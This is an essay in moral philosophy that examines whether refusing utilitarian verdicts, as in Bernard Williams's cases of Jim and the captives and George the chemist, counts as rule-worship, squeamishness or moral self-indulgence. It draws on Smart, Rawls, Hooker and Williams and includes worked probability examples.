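# The utilitarian charge that moral reluctance is mere squeamishness

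## Two dilemmas and the utilitarian verdict on them

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an action depends on its consequences for everyone's welfare. Critics have long complained that it sometimes requires repugnant acts, such as framing an innocent man to prevent a riot. Some utilitarians reply that if such an act really would leave the world better off, anyone who refuses to do it is being irrational or squeamish, or cares too much about keeping their own hands clean. Philosophers have argued about that reply since the 1950s, mostly using invented cases, and the same argument now comes up about people who are reluctant to build dangerous AI.

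The two best-known cases come from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He presented them in *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J.J.C. Smart defends the theory and Williams attacks it.

Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, wanders into the square of a small town, where twenty captives stand bound against a wall, facing armed men. The captain questions Jim, concludes that he is there by accident, and explains that he chose the captives at random from the inhabitants after protests against the government. His man Pedro is about to shoot them as a warning to the rest. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim considers grabbing a gun but sees that it would only get everyone killed, including him. The captives and the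 other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept it.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His poor health rules out some kinds of work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist tells him of a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such research. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, he says, the post will go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

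Williams admits that stories of this kind beg some questions. They fix the options in advance, leaving out, for example, where else George has applied, and they place the agent in the middle of a situation without explaining how he got there. Williams invites anyone who finds these limits crippling to rework the cases in richer form.

### How an act-utilitarian decides

Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences for everyone's welfare are at least as good as those of any alternative open to the agent. To apply it, one lists the options, works out the consequences of each, and compares them.

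A utilitarian can decide Jim's case in seconds. If he shoots, one captive dies and nineteen live. If he refuses, all twenty die, including the man he would have shot, so refusing does not help even that man. Jim's distress at shooting is real, but only one person feels it. George's case takes a little longer because it involves more kinds of consideration. If he accepts the job, his family has an income, his children are better off, and research he thinks harmful goes more slowly. If he refuses, his family's situation stays the same and the research goes faster. The main consideration against accepting is his unhappiness in the job, which matters more to the result than Jim's distress did because nothing else in George's case is as large as nineteen lives.

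So for the utilitarian, Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams thinks an act-utilitarian must regard both answers as *obviously* right, and that is a large part of his objection. He thinks George would be wrong to accept, but supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. In both cases, he objects that comparing outcomes leaves out something a person in that position would have to think about.

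Rule-utilitarians judge an act by a rule, and judge the rule by the consequences of people's following it. A rule against killing prisoners surely does a great deal of good, and a rule-utilitarian could tell Jim to refuse on that ground. He could also write an exception for cases like Jim's into the rule, and would then agree with the act-utilitarian. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, called the act version "extreme" and the rule version "restricted", and later took the terms "act" and "rule" from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. Smart is an act-utilitarian who thinks the rule version irrational. Only act-utilitarianism securely supports the verdicts on Jim and George.

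### Negative responsibility

An act-utilitarian can give no weight of its own to the natural defence of Jim's refusal, that Pedro would then be the one who kills. Williams traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that one is as responsible for what one allows or fails to prevent as for what one does. The doctrine follows from the act-utilitarian view that all that matters in the end is which states of affairs the world contains. On that view, what matters about Jim's choice is what will happen if he shoots and if he does not, and it makes no difference whether those results come about through Pedro's decision or Jim's own act. Pedro's readiness to shoot counts only as a fact about the circumstances, much as a coming storm would.

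Williams sees this as an extreme form of impartiality. Many moralists who are not utilitarians hold that it cannot matter, in itself, whether a benefit goes to me or to you. The act-utilitarian extends this principle to actions, so that it cannot matter, in itself, whether a harm is done by me or by you. On this view, George has no reason to refuse the job just because someone else would do it, and he has a reason to take it because the other chemist would pursue the work more zealously.

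Williams grants that if Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him he could have prevented the deaths. But he argues that Jim's refusal does not *make* Pedro shoot in any acceptable sense, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim that the refusal left him no alternative. Pedro has his own intentions, which act-utilitarianism treats only as causes of the outcome.

### Why the choice has to be reliable

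Most people who hear the Jim story for the first time start by doubting that the captain can be trusted. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams rules out this doubt by supposing that the agent faces "a reliable choice", meaning it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that the worse outcome, or something worse still, will follow unless the agent does the detestable thing. He also supposes that the act still has the better outcome once all its side effects are counted. He accepts that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good result must be to justify it, and he treats the example as meeting that requirement.

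Doubts about the captain's word matter less than they seem to. Let *p* be the probability that he keeps it. If Jim shoots, one person dies with probability *p* and twenty die with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected number of deaths (the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability) is 20 − 19*p*. If Jim refuses, it is 20. Shooting therefore leads to fewer expected deaths for any *p* above zero, which is what Williams means when he says that "some non-zero probability" is enough. Only a chance that the captain would relent and kill nobody if Jim refused could reverse this result. If that chance is *q*, refusing leads to 20 − 20*q* expected deaths, and shooting is better only when 19*p* is greater than 20*q*. Williams stipulates that *q* is zero.

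Suppose instead that a hijacker orders Jim to kill a bystander who was in no danger before, and will certainly kill twenty hostages if Jim refuses. If Jim obeys and the hijacker breaks his word, twenty-one people die. Killing the bystander therefore lowers the expected number of deaths only if the hijacker is more than 5% likely to keep his word. Distrust is relevant in that case, and Williams allows that giving in to threats is sometimes a bad bet. But he objects to the general claim that one can never be sure enough of a threatener, which he calls "a cop-out".

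Utilitarians also soften the story by appealing to side effects, such as possible damage to the agent's character or a bad precedent. Williams finds such appeals usually unconvincing. He gives the example of the claim that one particular lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth, which he thinks nobody would accept if it did not lead to the respectable answer. He also finds it hard to imagine who would take Jim's bizarre situation as a precedent, and George is too obscure for many people to follow his lead.

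This treats George's case a bit too quickly. Jonathan Glover, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed a scientist in almost the same position in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, and found several reasons to refuse. The weapons job might keep the scientist from more useful research, and taking it would lend the field some respectability among colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle might slightly improve the moral climate of science, and would leave him free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as he could get away with, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover also worries about self-disgust, since he thinks people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

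Together these may well be good reasons for most scientists to say no. But Glover also sees that one can always rewrite the example. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, the side effects may no longer be enough to justify refusing. That is why Williams stipulates that the side effects are already included in the calculation.

Arguing under such artificial conditions isolates the moral disagreement. If the facts are open, two people can agree on every moral question and still disagree about Jim, because one of them trusts the captain more than the other does. Fixing the facts also stops both sides from avoiding the moral question by disputing the consequences. Williams remarks that the utilitarian who piles up doubtful side effects and the anti-utilitarian who doubts every threat are making the same mistake, because each wants an argument from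 consequences for a feeling that never rested on consequences. Smart makes a similar stipulation from the other side. The person he accuses of irrationality has worked out the results, is confident that the calculation is impartial, and *knows* that breaking the rule will do more good. When someone lacks that confidence, Smart thinks the rule is often the better guide. A man deciding whether to get divorced, for instance, will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children.

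Few real choices satisfy the stipulation. A conclusion about Jim applies to an actual chemist only to the extent that the chemist knows what Jim knows.

### Three charges against the person who refuses

Suppose the choice is reliable and Jim still refuses. An act-utilitarian will say he did the wrong thing. Critics usually also want to fault his reasons, and they might have any of three quite different accusations in mind.

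One is irrational loyalty to a rule. Jim might say that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. In 1956 Smart called this kind of thinking "superstitious rule-worship". His immediate targets were rule-utilitarians, who presumably care about rules because they care about human happiness, yet stick to a rule when they know that breaking it would make people happier. In his half of Smart and Williams, he extends the suspicion to David Ross, who held that duties such as keeping promises bind us independently of their consequences. He also refers readers to an earlier discussion of rule worship by I.M. Crombie.

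Jim might have no rule in mind, but look at the man against the wall and find he cannot kill him. The critic calls this refusal mere distaste, an unpleasant feeling that should count for next to nothing beside nineteen lives. The famous wording, "a kind of self-indulgent squeamishness", comes from Williams, not Smart, and Williams put the charge into words in order to answer it. He thought it a powerful appeal, and one that people who are not utilitarians can also make. Smart's own remark about squeamish people is partly in their favour, since he thinks a utilitarian might have reason to want them around.

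Or Jim might accept that the killings will happen and care mainly that they do not happen through him. The critic then accuses him of protecting his own purity at other people's expense. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams describes this as accusing Jim of "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue", a phrase he credits to Glover, and uses "moral self-indulgence" as a general label for the charge.

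People often confuse the charges of rule-worship, squeamishness and self-indulgence, and the phrase "self-indulgent squeamishness" already mixes two of them. The first concerns a belief about rules, the second how much authority a feeling has, and the third a motive, so a reply to one may not answer the others. An official who would shoot a prisoner without a qualm if the regulations allowed it, and refuses only because they do not, may be a rule-worshipper but is hardly squeamish. Someone who recoils from the gun may not be thinking about himself, and so may be squeamish without being self-indulgent.

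Williams adds that the purity charge must mean more than that the agent knowingly did something utilitarians disapprove of. Otherwise only people who already accepted utilitarianism would see a fault, and the charge could not help to recommend the theory to anyone. It seems fair to apply the same condition to the charges of rule-worship and squeamishness, so that a critic who makes either charge against Jim has to point to something that a person who is not yet a utilitarian could recognise as a defect.

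## The charge of rule worship

When Smart accused rule-utilitarians of "superstitious rule-worship", he had an argument behind the insult. He does not number its steps, but they come to this:

1. A moral rule matters only because of the good that comes from people's following it.
2. In this case the agent knows that breaking the rule will do more good than keeping it.
3. If a rule matters only because of the good it does, nobody has a reason to keep it where keeping it does less good.
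4. So the agent has no reason to keep the rule here, and anyone who keeps it anyway is treating it as an idol.

A rule-utilitarian can hardly reject the opening claim, which seems to be his reason for having rules. The claim about what the agent knows is a stipulation. That leaves the claim that a rule no longer binds when keeping it does less good than breaking it, and Smart considers two ways of resisting it. The first is that keeping the rule is best in most cases. He thinks this is irrelevant to the particular case, and compares it to picking a man to play cricket for Australia because his brothers were good enough. The second is that it is better if everybody keeps the rule than if nobody does. In his half of Smart and Williams, he answers that these are not the only possibilities, because some people can keep a rule while others break it. If one person's breach would lead others to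 copy it, an act-utilitarian already counts that among its consequences.

The rule of the road looks like a harder case for Smart, since the only reason to drive on the left in Australia seems to be the rule itself. He replies by imagining a country of "super-anarchists" who always do the opposite of what the rule requires. If the rule there were to keep left, a sensible driver would keep right. He concludes that the rule is evidence of what other drivers will do, and that their behaviour is the reason for keeping left.

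Smart's 1956 paper gives no source for the phrase "rule-worship". A footnote on rule worship in Smart and Williams cites I.M. Crombie's essay *Social Clockwork and Utilitarian Morality*, published in 1953 in the collection *Christian Faith and Communist Faith*. The footnote does not say that Crombie coined the phrase. Smart's version is the one that became a standard objection, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists it first among the arguments against rule-utilitarianism.

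### The almanac that is right 99% of the time

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the *Nautical Almanac*, the book of tables that sailors used to find their position. Sailors go to sea with the astronomy already worked out, he pointed out, and people likewise go through life with the common questions of right and wrong already settled. The philosopher J.O. Urmson took the comparison as evidence that Mill was a rule-utilitarian. Smart thinks it supports only rules of thumb. He also finds it misleading, because the real almanac always agrees with the long calculation behind it, whereas moral rules have exceptions.

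Smart supposes that the sun, moon and planets behave almost as they do now, but with rare irregularities, so that the almanac gives the right position in 99% of cases, while a long calculation from the original data gives it every time. Sailors in a hurry would sensibly use the almanac, but it would be absurd for a sailor who had done the long calculation and got a different answer to go by the almanac. He also imagines sailors so devoted to the almanac that they throw overboard anyone who mentions the long calculation.

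Smart adds that if the navigator is likely enough to make slips in the long calculation, he may do better to stay with the almanac even though he knows it is sometimes wrong. The man who distrusts his own reasoning about his divorce is in the same position. Smart does not say how likely a slip must be, but this is easy to work out from his figure of 99%.

Suppose that breaking a certain rule is right in 1% of the cases it covers, and that a person's calculation comes out wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is the right one. Take 100,000 cases. Breaking the rule is right in 1,000 of them, and the calculation correctly favours breaking it in 950. In the other 99,000 cases the person ought to keep the rule, but the calculation wrongly favours breaking it in 5% of them, which is 4,950. The person therefore reaches the verdict "break it" 5,900 times and is right 950 times, or about 16% of the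 time. A more careful calculator does better:

| Error rate of the calculation | Correct "break it" verdicts | Mistaken "break it" verdicts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 91% |

If breaking the rule is right in a fraction *b* of cases and the calculation errs in a fraction *e*, the share of its verdicts for breaking the rule that are correct is *b*(1 − *e*) / [*b*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *b*)*e*]. This is more than half only when *e* is smaller than *b*, meaning that the calculation goes wrong less often than the rule does. If breaking the rule is right in only about 1% of cases, a calculation that is right 95% of the time will wrongly favor breaking it about five times for every real exception.

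An act-utilitarian also has to consider how much is at stake. At a 5% error rate, a verdict in favour of breaking the rule is about 5.2 times as likely to be mistaken as correct, so breaking it is worthwhile only if a justified breach would do more than 5.2 times as much good as a mistaken one would do harm. At a 0.1% error rate, the verdict is about ten times as likely to be correct as mistaken, but the person should still keep the rule if a mistaken breach would do, say, twenty times as much harm as a justified one would do good.

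Real mistakes are also likely to lean in one direction. Smart and Williams describes a man choosing between two jobs, who has informally promised to take the one that pays less. He may well overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job and underestimate the damage done by breaking his word. Suppose he still spots 95% of the real exceptions, but wishful thinking makes him see an exception in 10% of ordinary cases. When he concludes that he should break the promise, he is then right only about 9% of the time. Repeating the calculation helps if the new mistakes are independent of the old ones. If two independent calculations, each with a 5% error rate, both favour breaking the rule, they are right about 78% of the time. But the man will probably want the better-paid job just as much the second time, so he is likely to repeat his mistakes.

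The 1% figure is an average, and a person may be able to see that a particular case is unusual. If the case belongs to a recognisable group in which one in ten is an exception, a verdict that it is an exception, made with a 5% error rate, is right 68% of the time. Jim's situation is unusual in this way, and he can see this with hardly any calculation.

So a person who calculates that breaking a rule would do more good, but keeps it anyway, is not necessarily guilty of rule worship. She can claim that the rule's record is better evidence than her own calculation. She is then denying that she *knows* the breach will do more good, and Smart's accusation applies only to someone who knows this. If she became sure, she would have to find another defence or break the rule. The Cambridge philosopher G.E. Moore took this self-distrust to its limit, arguing on act-utilitarian grounds that one should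 never think as an act-utilitarian in a concrete case. Smart believes that Moore exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and people's unconscious bias, but he accepts that the view has a rational basis and does not count it as rule worship. He also expects that an act-utilitarian who counts all the less obvious effects will rarely conclude that he should break a generally useful rule, so the charge applies to far fewer people than it may seem to.

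### The desert-island promise

Smart also gives an example that involves almost no doubt about the facts. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken people's faith in promises generally. It would slightly weaken his own habit of keeping promises, and he would have to lie, which he would dislike, whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted. He still thinks the rational thing is to give the money to the hospital.

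He then admits that he is "pretty sure that in practice I myself would keep the promise". He does not take this as an objection, because the question is what he ought to do, not what his habits would make him do. He also thinks other people would be rational to condemn him for giving the money to the hospital if they found out, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle. Here he uses the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's distinction between how useful an act is and how useful it is to praise or blame it. Condemning him would help preserve the general habit of keeping promises, which is worth preserving even though he was right to break this one.

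The admission does not refute Smart's argument, since people often fail to do what they think best, but it helps to show what rule worship is. Smart allows that someone who dives in to save a drowning man has no time to think, but he himself would have had the whole journey home to deliberate. He would then have done something he thought he had no good reason to do, without believing that the rule obliged him to do it. A rule-worshipper does believe this, so two people can keep the same promise and only one of them be guilty of rule worship. The admission is also slight evidence against Smart's suggestion that people who keep rules in such cases are muddled, because he expects that he would do the same with a clear head.

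When Smart retells the story in Smart and Williams, he leaves out the admission and raises the stakes. The dying man wants his gold to go to the South Australian Jockey Club, but the Royal Adelaide Hospital badly needs a new X-ray machine. Smart asks whether anyone could deny, without being open to a charge of heartlessness, that he did right in giving the gold to the hospital, and tells the reader to think of the people dying of painful tumours.

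Smart lets the deontologist, who holds that some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than their consequences, reply that his rules are what protect mankind from the worst atrocities. People who are willing to starve millions for the sake of future generations, the deontologist says, are thinking about consequences just as Smart recommends. Smart accepts that such measures would be right if they were known to be the only way to save far more people from something worse. But he thinks that tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of a future utopia are wrong about the facts, because nobody can make such large-scale predictions. As with the almanac, the case for keeping a rule against one's own calculations is strongest where a mistaken breach would do enormous harm and the forecast is poor. Act-utilitarians can agree with deontologists about such cases, though for different reasons.

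### Whether rule-utilitarianism collapses

A rule-utilitarian accused of rule worship can reply that if breaking the rule does more good in some kind of case, the rule was badly drafted and needs an exception. The American philosopher David Lyons argued in 1965 that this reply makes rule-utilitarianism require the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Smart and Williams give a short version of his argument. Suppose that breaking a rule R in circumstances C has the best possible consequences. This is evidence that "do R except in C" is a better rule than R. The same reasoning applies to every other such exception, so whatever would lead an act-utilitarian to break a rule would lead a rule-utilitarian to amend it.

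Even "Do not walk on the grass" requires the same acts as act-utilitarianism once the rule mentions how many people have already crossed. It might seem to be an exception, because a few people can cross a lawn without harming it but many would ruin it, so it seems best for some people to break the rule as long as most do not. Lyons replies that crossing when few others have crossed is a different kind of act from crossing after many have.

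Smart goes further, doubting that any rule short of "maximize probable benefit" could be relied on to deal with the indefinite number of situations that nobody has foreseen. In that case an adequate rule-utilitarianism would have only this one rule and so would be act-utilitarianism. He had reached a similar conclusion in 1956 by a different argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin held that when two moral rules conflict, people may decide the case on its merits. If "do whatever has the best results" is itself one of the rules, it conflicts with any other rule whose observance would not have the best results, so people will always be deciding on the merits.

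Smart did find one kind of case that he thought needed different treatment. In his example, the government in wartime England asks people not to heat their homes above 50°F, and a few warm houses would do no harm. A lone act-utilitarian who knows that nearly everyone else will comply can secretly turn up the heating. But in a community made up entirely of act-utilitarians, each person's decision depends on what the others will do, and the others face the same problem. Smart's solution is for each of them to disobey with some small probability *p*, for example by throwing dice and turning up the heating only after a certain number of sixes in a row. Let *m* be the number of people, *a* the benefit to each person who disobeys, and *f*(*n*) the damage when *n* people do. The best *p* maximises *mpa* minus the expected value of *f*(*n*). Smart expects it to be so close to zero that in practice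 everyone would comply.

This complication does not help the rule-utilitarian much with Smart's original objection. If he keeps his rules simple, he will sometimes have to follow one when he knows that breaking it would do more good. If he writes in every exception, his theory is no longer distinct from act-utilitarianism. A reply has to show either that there is good reason not to add the exceptions or that following a simple rule is reasonable even when breaking it would do more good, and ideally both.

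### Rawls on promises

A reply already existed when Smart published his paper. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1955) distinguished two ways of thinking about rules. On what he calls the summary view, a rule summarizes what people have found best in past cases. For example, someone might decide several times, on utilitarian grounds, not to tell a dying person the truth about his illness, and then make a rule of it. Anyone may reconsider such a rule when a case looks unusual. Smart's imaginary almanac is a rule of this kind.

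On the practice view, rules define an activity that could not exist without them. A person can run and slide without rules, but he can steal a base only in a game of baseball. If a batter asked for four strikes because he thought it would be best on the whole, people would take it as a joke. Rawls thinks that promising is a practice in this sense, and that its point is for the promisor to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that other people can make plans. Someone whose only defence for breaking a promise is that doing so was best on the whole has not understood what a promise is. Promisors do have some defences, and one may be that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

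Rawls can accept that good results justify the practice of promising, and that breaking this particular promise would do more good. But he denies that the promisor therefore has no reason to keep it. The utilitarian principle applies to the practice, and under that practice the promisor is not free to apply the principle again to his own case.

He applies this to a son's secret promise to his dying father about the family estate, a case very like the desert-island promise. As a promisor, the son may not weigh the case on its merits. If he instead criticises the practice itself, he will find good utilitarian reasons not to allow secret promisors a general defence, because it would make it impossible to ask for or give a kind of promise that people often want. So he will leave the practice as it is, and as a promisor he still may not weigh his own case on its merits.

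Rawls treats punishment in the same way. Critics claim that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man as a deterrent, and Rawls replies by asking which officials would have the power to do it. He imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges and officials stage the trial of an innocent man during a crime wave. Nobody could tell whether a convict had really been guilty, everybody would worry about being next, and there would be little to stop officials from abusing the power. A utilitarian would be unlikely to set up such an institution, even if he could imagine a single occasion on which it would do good.

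This is a good objection to treating promises like positions in an almanac, but it leaves part of Smart's question unanswered. The rescued man can agree that promising should not include a general utilitarian defence and still break his promise in secret, without proposing any change to the practice. The rules of baseball settle how many strikes a batter has, but not whether he should walk off the field to help someone who has collapsed. Rawls shows that the man would be breaking his promise by any standard that promisors recognise, but Rawls still needs to explain why a utilitarian should care about this in the one case where caring does less good.

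Rawls's reply also covers only some moral rules, and he says himself that others fit the summary view. Promising depends on a practice, whereas Jim could shoot a captive in a place with no shared rules. So if Jim refuses because one must never kill the innocent, he cannot easily use Rawls's defence of promises.

### Hooker and Mintoff on keeping a rule

Brad Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers the collapse argument by distinguishing two things that a rule-consequentialist (a rule-utilitarian who allows for goods besides welfare) might compare. Lyons's reasoning works if one compares the results of perfect compliance with each rule. Hooker instead compares the results of teaching people a code and having them accept it. A rule against stealing with a long list of exceptions is hard to teach. It tempts people to decide that one of the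 exceptions applies to them, and it leaves everyone else less confident that their property is safe. Adding an exception to the code may therefore do more harm than good, even if the exception would do good each time someone used it correctly.

He gives a numerical example. Once people have accepted the simple code A, it is worth *n*, and the more complicated and demanding code B is worth *n* + 5. But teaching A to a new generation reduces its value by 1, and teaching B reduces its value by 7. The totals are *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so the simpler code is better. This seems a sufficient answer to Lyons, since on this account a rule does not always get better when one adds an exception for every case in which breaking it would do good.

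But the success of this reply brings back the charge of rule worship. If the best code is simple, it will sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good, and a person who knows this can ask why she should follow it. Many consequentialists answer that rules are a good way of making decisions but do not determine which acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Smart among the many act-consequentialists who do not recommend calculating the consequences of every act, partly because people lack information and make mistakes. This is the defence from fallibility again, and it does not apply when the person knows that breaking the rule would do more good.

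In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker argues that rule-consequentialism gives a better impartial justification than its rivals for the moral rules that people find convincing on reflection. He does not start from a commitment to producing as much good as possible and then bring in rules as the means. This denies Smart's assumption that rule-utilitarians want rules only because they are ultimately concerned with happiness. Someone who accepts the theory because it fits her considered beliefs, including the belief that stealing can be wrong even when it does slightly more good, does not contradict herself by refusing to steal.

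However, the theory now depends on moral convictions that Smart would not accept as evidence. He thinks common moral opinion is partly superstitious, and he suspects that childhood conditioning explains the feelings that conflict with utilitarianism. People who share his suspicion will not be impressed that a theory fits those feelings, but others can reply that the appeal of maximising happiness is a moral conviction too. Either way, the rule-consequentialist no longer faces the charge of inconsistency, and the remaining disagreement is about which convictions to trust.

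Joe Mintoff's article *Rule Worship and the Stability of Intention* connects the charge with the stability of people's plans. People form intentions partly so that they can stop deliberating, and intentions would be of little use if people dropped them whenever something else looked slightly better. A defender of rules can say the same about adopting a rule. On this view, adopting a rule gives a person some reason to keep it, even when a fresh comparison would favour breaking it. As with Rawls, the disputed premise is that a rule which matters for its results gives no reason to follow it where the results are worse. The comparison explains why people should not reopen every question, but it is less convincing once a person has reopened one and is sure of the answer. If I have resolved to take the motorway and then learn that an accident has closed it, sticking to my resolution would be silly,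 however useful firm plans are. So the comparison needs a further argument that a sincere commitment can bind somebody who now sees that breaking it would be better.

### Rules and the people they protect

Smart also suspects deontologists such as Ross of rule worship, although the original argument does not fit them. In Smart and Williams, he objects that Ross's duty to keep promises looks too much like a human convention to be an ultimate principle. He also says that deontologists must answer the charge that it is heartless to prefer following a rule to preventing suffering.

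A deontologist can deny that a rule matters only because of the good it does. If he refuses to kill a man because he thinks the man has a claim on him not to be killed, "Do not kill the innocent" is a short way of saying that everyone has such a claim, and his concern is for the man. He would have the same reason to hold back if every rulebook disappeared. Likewise, someone who keeps the desert-island promise may be thinking of his friend, who trusted him with the money and could do nothing about it himself. It would be odd to accuse either of them of worshipping a rule.

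Ross holds that we have a *prima facie* duty to keep a promise, which can give way to a weightier duty, and he also recognises a duty to help others. He could therefore agree that the gold should go to the hospital when dying patients are waiting for an X-ray machine. He disagrees with Smart more clearly when the hospital would do only slightly more good than the jockey club. Rawls reports, and sympathises with, Ross's complaint that an act-utilitarian promisor could justify breaking his word however slight the advantage. That complaint is easy to forget in Smart's version of the story, where the patients have painful tumours.

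Smart gives reasons for limiting the charge. In Smart and Williams, he offers his objection to deontology as a way of persuading people who care about human welfare, and accepts that a philosopher who thinks moral principles are simply true, as Ross does, could resist it. Some people care about the present generation but not about later ones, and Smart says he can accuse them only of limited vision, not of confusion or superstition, because they differ from him about ultimate ends. He should say the same about a deontologist whose ultimate concern is with his own treatment of the person in front of him. Smart also concedes that it is harder to argue against a "restrained deontology" that adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle.

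A better utilitarian reply to this deontologist is that the other people are persons too. If Jim cares about the captives, why should he let twenty die to avoid killing one? The deontologist will probably say that each captive's claim limits what Jim may do to him, and that Jim's task is not to minimize the number of violated claims. Many people find this hard to accept when the numbers are large. Calling one side rule-worshippers does not settle this serious disagreement about what people owe each other.

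Jim's case is also awkward for the deontologist because the captives want him to accept. Before he picks anyone, each of them is certain to die if he refuses and has a 19 in 20 chance of living if he accepts and chooses at random. If Jim refuses out of respect for the captives, he has to explain why he is overriding their request. Perhaps he can, since the man he picks may change his mind when he sees the gun. But if Jim would refuse even when that man still wanted him to go ahead, and his only reason was that one must never kill the innocent, Smart's charge would begin to apply to him.

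## The charge of squeamishness and Williams's answer

Someone who has no rule in mind when he refuses to shoot is not a rule-worshipper. A utilitarian can still ask why he refuses. If he seems to refuse because he finds the act horrible, the utilitarian will ask how much his horror should count. People who call the refusal squeamish think it should count for very little, perhaps nothing.

In Smart and Williams, Williams calls the charge a familiar weapon of utilitarianism, though he names no utilitarian who has used it. Applied to Jim, the reasoning has five steps:

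1. Jim's horror at shooting is a bad experience, and only one person has it.
2. If we leave the horror out, shooting has much the best consequences, so it is the right act.
3. Jim is horrified because he thinks shooting is wrong. Since it is right, his horror is irrational, and it does no good.
4. To give an irrational feeling a lot of weight is to encourage it.
5. So the horror should count for little or nothing, and if Jim refuses because of it, he is indulging himself at the captives' expense.

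The later steps are hardly needed in Jim's case. Suppose that each captive would otherwise live another forty years, and Jim another fifty. Nineteen deaths would then mean the loss of 760 years of life. Even if shooting the man made the rest of Jim's life worthless to him, he would lose 50 years, about a fifteenth as much. He would also be unhappy if he refused, so the calculation should include only the difference between his unhappiness in the two cases.

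George's case is closer. Suppose the job is worth 30 units of welfare to his wife and children, slowing the research is worth 10 to everyone else, and working in the laboratory would cause George 50 units of misery. He should refuse if his misery counts in full, but accept if it counts for less than 80% of its strength. So what he ought to do could depend on the claims that his misery is irrational and that counting it would encourage it.

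The claim about encouragement is the weakest of the five. A nurse who sedates a frightened patient before an injection gives weight to a fear she thinks irrational, and she probably does not make it any worse. Whether giving weight to George's misery would encourage such feelings is a question of fact, and he makes his choice once and more or less in private. At best, the claim justifies giving his feelings somewhat less weight, and a utilitarian needs another argument for ignoring them altogether.

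### The prejudiced majority

Williams thinks a strict utilitarian has a strong one. He imagines a society with a small racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm and may do them a little good. The others are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, or even the knowledge of their presence, very disagreeable. Someone proposes removing the minority in some way. Programmes to change the majority's attitudes would be slow and would probably fail. If the minority is small enough and the majority uncomfortable enough, adding up everyone's welfare may well favour removal.

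Suppose that the minority has 1,000 members and that removal would reduce each member's welfare by 5 units, or 5,000 in all. If their presence reduces each prejudiced citizen's welfare by 0.01 units, removal increases total welfare once there are more than 500,000 such citizens. Discounting the prejudice only raises this threshold, to 5 million citizens if the utilitarian counts it at a tenth of its strength and to 50 million if he counts it at a hundredth. For any weight greater than zero, a large enough number of prejudiced citizens would still justify removal on this calculation.

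A utilitarian who wants to give the prejudiced feelings no weight has to explain why, and Williams offers an explanation. The feelings are irrational by utilitarian standards, so a thoroughly utilitarian person would not have them, or would discount them if he did. It seems unreasonable for him to give such feelings a weight in other people that he would not give them in himself. He should therefore hold that a pain does not count at all if someone feels it only because of a view that is irrational by utilitarian standards.

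George's misery is a pain of this kind. Without it, the utilitarian calculation favours taking the job. He would be miserable because he thinks it wrong to do such research, and by utilitarian standards he is mistaken. The principle that protects the minority therefore excludes his misery from the calculation, along with Jim's horror. Williams argues that a utilitarian who dislikes the verdict on George cannot avoid it by pointing out how unhappy George would be. He does not recommend that anyone ignore these feelings.

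One might object that the calculation should include George's misery from the start. With the figures above, his misery at full weight makes the job the worse choice, so his belief that he ought to refuse would be true, and his misery would no longer look irrational. The utilitarian presumably leaves it out at first because George does not object to the job on the ground that it would make him miserable. He thinks that helping with such weapons is wrong in itself, and an act-utilitarian thinks it is not. On the act-utilitarian's view, George would be right by accident, and would still be miserable because of a mistaken belief.

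I find the breadth of the principle more troubling. A man terrified of harmless spiders also suffers because of a mistake, and any humane utilitarian would count his terror.

A utilitarian could confine the principle to mistaken moral views, but that has awkward results too. If a widow is distressed because a hospital has kept her husband's organs for teaching, and her only reason is a belief about what we owe the dead, her distress would count for nothing. Williams says classical utilitarians took every form of unhappiness into account, and a utilitarian may prefer to stay with them and protect the minority by other means, such as pointing to the fear and violence that such policies bring. He can then count George's misery, but the minority's safety will depend on whether the policies cause more unhappiness than they remove.

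### Feelings that express a judgement

All of this treats Jim's horror as an unpleasant experience, like a headache that shooting would give him. Williams replies that Jim will not see it that way unless he is already a utilitarian. To Jim, the horror expresses the thought that it would be wrong to shoot this man. Similarly, someone who feels sick at the idea of betraying a friend is not predicting nausea and weighing it as a drawback.

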